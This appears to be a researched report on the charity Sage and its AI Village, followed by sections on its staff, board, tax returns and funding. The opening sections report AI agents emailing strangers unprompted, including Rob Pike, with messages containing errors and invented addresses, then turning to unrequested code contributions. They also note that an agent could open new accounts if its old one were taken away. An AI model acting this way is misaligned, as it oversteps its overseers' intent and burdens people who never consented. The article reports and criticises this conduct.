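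Many of the recipients were well-known programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 found some of their addresses in the public records of code changes on GitHub, where an address can appear even if the programmer's profile hides it. On Christmas morning, Pacific time, it emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14 and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, at 10:28. At 10:43 it sent Rob Pike the email that took four sessions.

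Pike helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The email praised both and thanked Pike for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. Pike posted it on Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply condemning the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the planet and society. He added, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Van Rossum replied to the agents, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, told them that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this.

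Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* sympathises with Pike but notes that in the 1980s he designed a program that posted machine-generated text to a Usenet discussion group and fooled many readers. This is a fair point about Pike, but it has no bearing on whether the other recipients should have received their emails.

The programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, using transcripts that the Village's website loads in the background. Willison found the Village interesting as a test of AI models, but objected to it wasting uninvolved people's time. He thought only a human should decide to contact a stranger, and no human had reviewed these messages. Signing them "Claude Opus 4.5" made matters worse, because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

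Sage had had some warning, because in the autumn the agents had emailed more than 50 charities while trying to reduce global poverty, and then sent over 120 emails to promote a puzzle game. On 21 November Sage published an analysis of about 300 emails that the Claude agents had sent to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, though the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Willison thought the analysis "completely misses the point", because he saw the problem as sending real people unsolicited emails at all, whether or not they were accurate.

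Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter that the agents hadn't been emailing many people until recently, so Sage hadn't "really grappled" with the matter. The agents had email accounts because Sage wanted to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but Pike had had a strong negative experience and other people had reacted worse than Sage expected. He wrote that, in retrospect, Sage should probably have acted when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. Hawking's scathing article on the technology site Gizmodo, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, quotes another part of the reply, in which Binksmith defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important".

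On 26 December Sage added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited emails. The agents stopped, but some started preparing contributions to other people's software. Thirty-seven minutes after the instruction was announced, Binksmith told them not to do that or post comments on GitHub. The agents spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent and building a web form where people could ask for help.

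Binksmith's explanation doesn't really answer the objection about consent. He weighed the harm the emails had done, and each recipient did lose only a little time. But the recipients hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, whether or not they liked the emails. Each email carried a notice that Sage publishes conversations with its agents by default, but recipients had no choice about the first message. The agents' poor judgement was only partly to blame for the episode, because Sage knew they were sending bulk email when it asked them for as many acts as possible towards a variety of people.

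Under the new rule, an agent may write only to people who have contacted it first, so strangers should not get unsolicited messages. This rule is better than the reasons Binksmith gave for it. Sage relies on the agents to obey the rule, but Willison came to accept that some instruction of this kind was necessary. An agent with free use of a computer could open a new email account even if Sage took away the old one.

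Willison (2026) still wanted experimenters to keep a human in the loop for any outbound action that affects other people. He argued this after an AI-run business elsewhere had sent mistaken orders to suppliers and poor drawings to the police. Human review would catch mistakes, which Sage's rule doesn't do. But Sage's rule is stricter on consent, because a reviewer could still approve an email that the recipient hadn't asked for. The drawback for the Village is that Sage can no longer find out whether its agents could persuade a stranger to help them.

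## Staff, board and money

Sage's staff work remotely. In 2024 two of the three employees lived in London and one in the United States. Sage is a Delaware corporation, but in 2023 it spent $185,195 of its $230,053 total in Europe, according to the return on Siviq. An outside firm, Abraham Rowe's Good Structures, helps run the charity and provides a part-time chief operating officer.

*SAGE FUTURE INC SAGE*, an online copy of Internal Revenue Service data, dates Sage's tax-exemption ruling to May 2024, two years after the organisation began. The page gives that month as the date Sage was established, which may explain why GoFundMe says "Established 2024".

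### A board of founders

The board has three voting members, the founders Lifland, Ho and Yagudin. Lifland is its president. Binksmith runs the charity but doesn't have a vote.

In 2024 the board members discussed ideas with Binksmith on Slack every day and held a call every three weeks. Lifland expected to spend one to three hours a week on strategy, fundraising and product advice, and Ho about one hour a week, partly on engineering decisions. Yagudin preferred to think hard about Sage for about a week each quarter.

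The directors knew the charity well, but they weren't much of an outside check on it. Yagudin had developed the first concepts for both AI Digest and Fatebook, so closing either would have meant judging a colleague's idea. Sage said in 2024 that it was open to adding more independent members and a wider range of expertise. It particularly wanted someone with long experience of building and running organisations. It was also interested in people who knew communications or policy, and possibly a director with a large audience.

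On its tax returns, Sage counted none of its three directors as independent in 2023 and two in 2024, though they were the same three people. Independence on Form 990, the yearly return, is mostly about money. Broadly, a director counts as independent if the charity doesn't employ them, doesn't pay them more than $10,000 a year as a contractor, and has no significant financial dealings with them or their family. A founder can be independent one year and not the next, depending on what paid work they do.

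The 2024 return is also unreliable on how Sage governs itself. For 2023, Sage reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy, under which officers declared their conflicts every year and stayed out of affected decisions. For 2024, it said it had no such policy and hadn't given the board a copy of the return before filing. Sage may have dropped these practices, but the 2024 return has other mistakes, so these answers may be careless errors too.

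Sage doesn't seem to have announced a new director since. The four advisers listed on AI Digest's hiring page are the three founders and Kokotajlo. AI Digest has no separate list of directors.

### From one full-time employee to a team of four

For most of 2023, Binksmith was the only person working full-time at Sage. As acting director, he designed and built the products, managed contractors, and handled operations and publicity. Among the contractors, Jarred Filmer led work on the Chrome version of Fatebook, Francis Priestland helped with the Slack version, and Hanna Pálya wrote most of the questions for the Estimation Game in about four and a half hours a month.

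Sage began to divide into two teams in 2024. Zak Miller, a software engineer and former philosophy professor, joined in July to build explainers for AI Digest. Jonny Spicer, a former engineer at Amazon and the property site Zoopla, was due to start work on Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions in September. Sage was trying to hire one more person for each team, so it was still investing in forecasting as much as in AI Digest.

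In an older advert for the AI Digest post, *Member of Technical Staff, AI Digest*, Sage sought someone to build explainers and get to know policymakers, think tanks and journalists. Sage wanted candidates to have at least two of three main qualifications, one of which was experience in policy or journalism. Applicants faced a coding test, a paid take-home task, an interview and a paid work trial. AI Digest later said it had found hiring difficult in 2024.

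By June 2025 the AI Digest team consisted of Binksmith, Miller and Shoshannah Tekofsky. Binksmith, who had gone from acting director to director, spent three-quarters of his time on it. Tekofsky, who has a doctorate in data science and had worked in the games industry, ran outreach and also wrote explainers and blog posts. Miller led the AI Village and expected to spend most of the next few months on it. This left little time for explainers. AI Digest had more than 40 ideas for new projects but said it would have to hire to carry out more of them.

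In Sage's next job advert, AI Digest described itself as a team of three looking for one person to "build and study" the Village. The current advert is almost the same, except that the team now has four members and wants more than one recruit. The fourth member is George Ingebretsen, who probably filled the earlier vacancy. AI Digest lists him as a member of technical staff, like Miller and Tekofsky, but doesn't describe his role further.

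AI Digest no longer asks for policy experience. It mainly wants a very good engineer who can judge which developments in AI matter and work with little supervision. Writing ability and a large social-media following are optional. The suggested projects include giving the agents bank accounts and making AI-narrated videos of the Village. Another would let Sage save a copy of the whole Village, including the agents' computers, then rerun events from that point with something changed. This would partly provide the repeated experiments that the Village has lacked.

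Spicer isn't among the four people listed in November 2026. The list covers only AI Digest, so someone else at Sage could still be working on forecasting, but Sage doesn't seem to name a forecasting team anywhere. In two years, Sage has gone from trying to build two teams of equal size to recruiting only for the Village.

### The accounts

Sage's returns for its first three years give the following totals. The 2022 income and assets come from the IRS data, and the 2022 spending is calculated from the changes shown on Siviq.

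| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $721,637 | $227,943 | $493,694 |
| 2023 | $3,975 | $230,053 | $267,616 |
| 2024, as reported | $1,506,449 | $698,647 | $807,802 |

Sage ended 2023 with $267,616 in cash. However, it marked its 2024 return as its first and reported zero assets at the start of that year.

The main form, which Siviq reproduces, lists Sage's 2024 income apart from interest as $1,501,841. The schedule where a charity shows how much support it gets from the public lists only $1,234,225. The difference of $267,616 is exactly the cash left over from 2023. The most likely explanation is that whoever prepared the return counted the old balance as new income. If so, Sage received about $1.24 million in 2024, and the year-end figure of $807,802 is correct.

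Spending tripled in 2024, but much of the increase came from the unexplained legal bill of $215,866 and from $98,000 in "outgoing grants", for which the return lists no recipients. Together these made up 45% of spending. Without them, Sage spent about $385,000, compared with about $215,000 in 2023 excluding that year's legal fees. That is still substantial growth, which fits with Sage hiring two more employees in the second half of 2024.

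The 2023 return also splits Sage's programme costs by project. Forecasting cost $63,364 and AI Digest cost $77,013, although AI Digest opened only that October and had no staff of its own yet. The 2024 return does not give this split.

Sage's return for 2025, the year the Village opened, doesn't seem to be public yet. Sage signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, the last day allowed with an extension, and may file the 2025 return just as late.

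### Grants in 2024

After a year without donations, Sage received two grants of $550,000 each from Open Philanthropy in May 2024. One, from Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, was for developing and maintaining forecasting tools. The other was for AI Digest's explainers and demos, which Open Philanthropy counted as work on the risks of advanced AI. The equal amounts match Sage's plan at the time for two equal teams. The contract for the 2025 survey questions followed that November and was worth $7,275, according to Good Ventures.

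The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, gave Sage a $10,000 "speculation grant", a payment made before the full evaluation. It gave Sage no money in the main round.

### The three budgets for 2025

In June 2025 AI Digest sought money for the twelve months from May. It presented three budgets, which covered AI Digest and the Village but not the epistemics team.

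| Budget | Cost | Full-time equivalent staff | Marketing | Running AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | $100,000 | $90,000 |

Even the smallest budget was more than all of Sage spent in 2024. It would have kept the existing team and paid for a new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks. The middle budget, which AI Digest strongly preferred, would have added two researchers or engineers and allowed at least one major release a month. The largest was meant to prepare AI Digest for an intelligence explosion, though AI Digest admitted that hiring so quickly would be hard. Running the Village around the clock would have cost another $500,000 a year under any of the budgets, unless AI companies provided their models for free.

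Several donors came forward:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000, including a $20,000 speculation grant that Sage had already received.
- The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, expected to give $100,000 for the Village.
- Kokotajlo announced a gift of $100,000, and Jenner one of $25,000, both made directly to Sage.
- Four regrantors, who each had a budget to give away through Manifund, contributed about $97,000, according to Manifund. Becker accounted for $71,700 of this.

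These come to about $490,000 if the first two paid in full. Thomas Larsen also announced a $10,000 donation, which may be part of the Manifund total.

Only one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three groups of evaluators recommended the $170,000 for Sage. The evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how far to rely on each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes the entire sum to the "Freedom" group. The main group and the "Fairness" group recommended nothing, and a calculation based on the average of everyone's estimates also produced no recommendation for Sage. For comparison, the recommendation for Lifland's other organisation, the AI Futures Project, was about $2 million.

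Whether AI Digest met any of its budgets depended mostly on Open Philanthropy. The person handling its application there had tentatively favoured paying for the whole Continuation budget, or $100,000 to $200,000 less. A grant of that size, $600,000 to $800,000, would have brought AI Digest's total to about $1.1 to $1.3 million, comfortably above the Continuation budget but short of the Growth budget. Without any grant from Open Philanthropy, the other known gifts would have covered only about three-fifths of the Continuation budget.

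Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving later in 2025, doesn't seem to have published any grant to Sage from that year or from 2026. Sage has not said publicly which budget it met. But at the end of May 2025 it had only enough money to last until about February 2026, and it was still operating and advertising for staff that November, so it must have found more. A team of four would fit a budget between the Continuation and Growth budgets, though Sage may have hired the fourth person with money raised later.

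### Relying on one funder

Sage depended on the Future Fund for nearly all its income in 2022, and on Open Philanthropy for most of it in 2024. Open Philanthropy's two grants made up 73% of the income on Sage's 2024 return, or about 89% of what Sage received that year if the return counted the old balance as income.

This has advantages for a small charity. Sage spent only $14,021 on fundraising in 2024, about 2% of its budget, and its few staff could spend their time on the products. Open Philanthropy also made its grants under two separate programmes, so it might have kept supporting AI Digest even if it had lost interest in forecasting.

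In mid-2025, AI Digest had about nine months' worth of money in reserve. It wanted at least a year's worth so that it could plan and attract good staff. It expected to hear more from Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, in late June. If Open Philanthropy had refused funding then, AI Digest would have had about eight months to replace it while also trying to recruit engineers.

A large funder can also discourage smaller ones. Neel Nanda gave a token amount through Manifund but wanted to understand Sage's finances better before giving more, because its budgets were so large. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the project and praised Sage's ability to make good software. But according to Becker, Chen worried that other funders could easily consider the grant themselves. Becker thought those funders weren't ambitious enough about the Village, and gave Sage the rest of that year's regranting budget.

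The gifts of 2025 made Sage less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Sage could expect more than three times as much from other donors as it had received from all sources other than Open Philanthropy in 2024. But some of the new donors were close to Sage. Kokotajlo advises the Village and wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, and Becker disclosed a friendship with Lifland and Yagudin. They knew the work well, but gifts from strangers would be stronger evidence that Sage can raise money outside its own circle.
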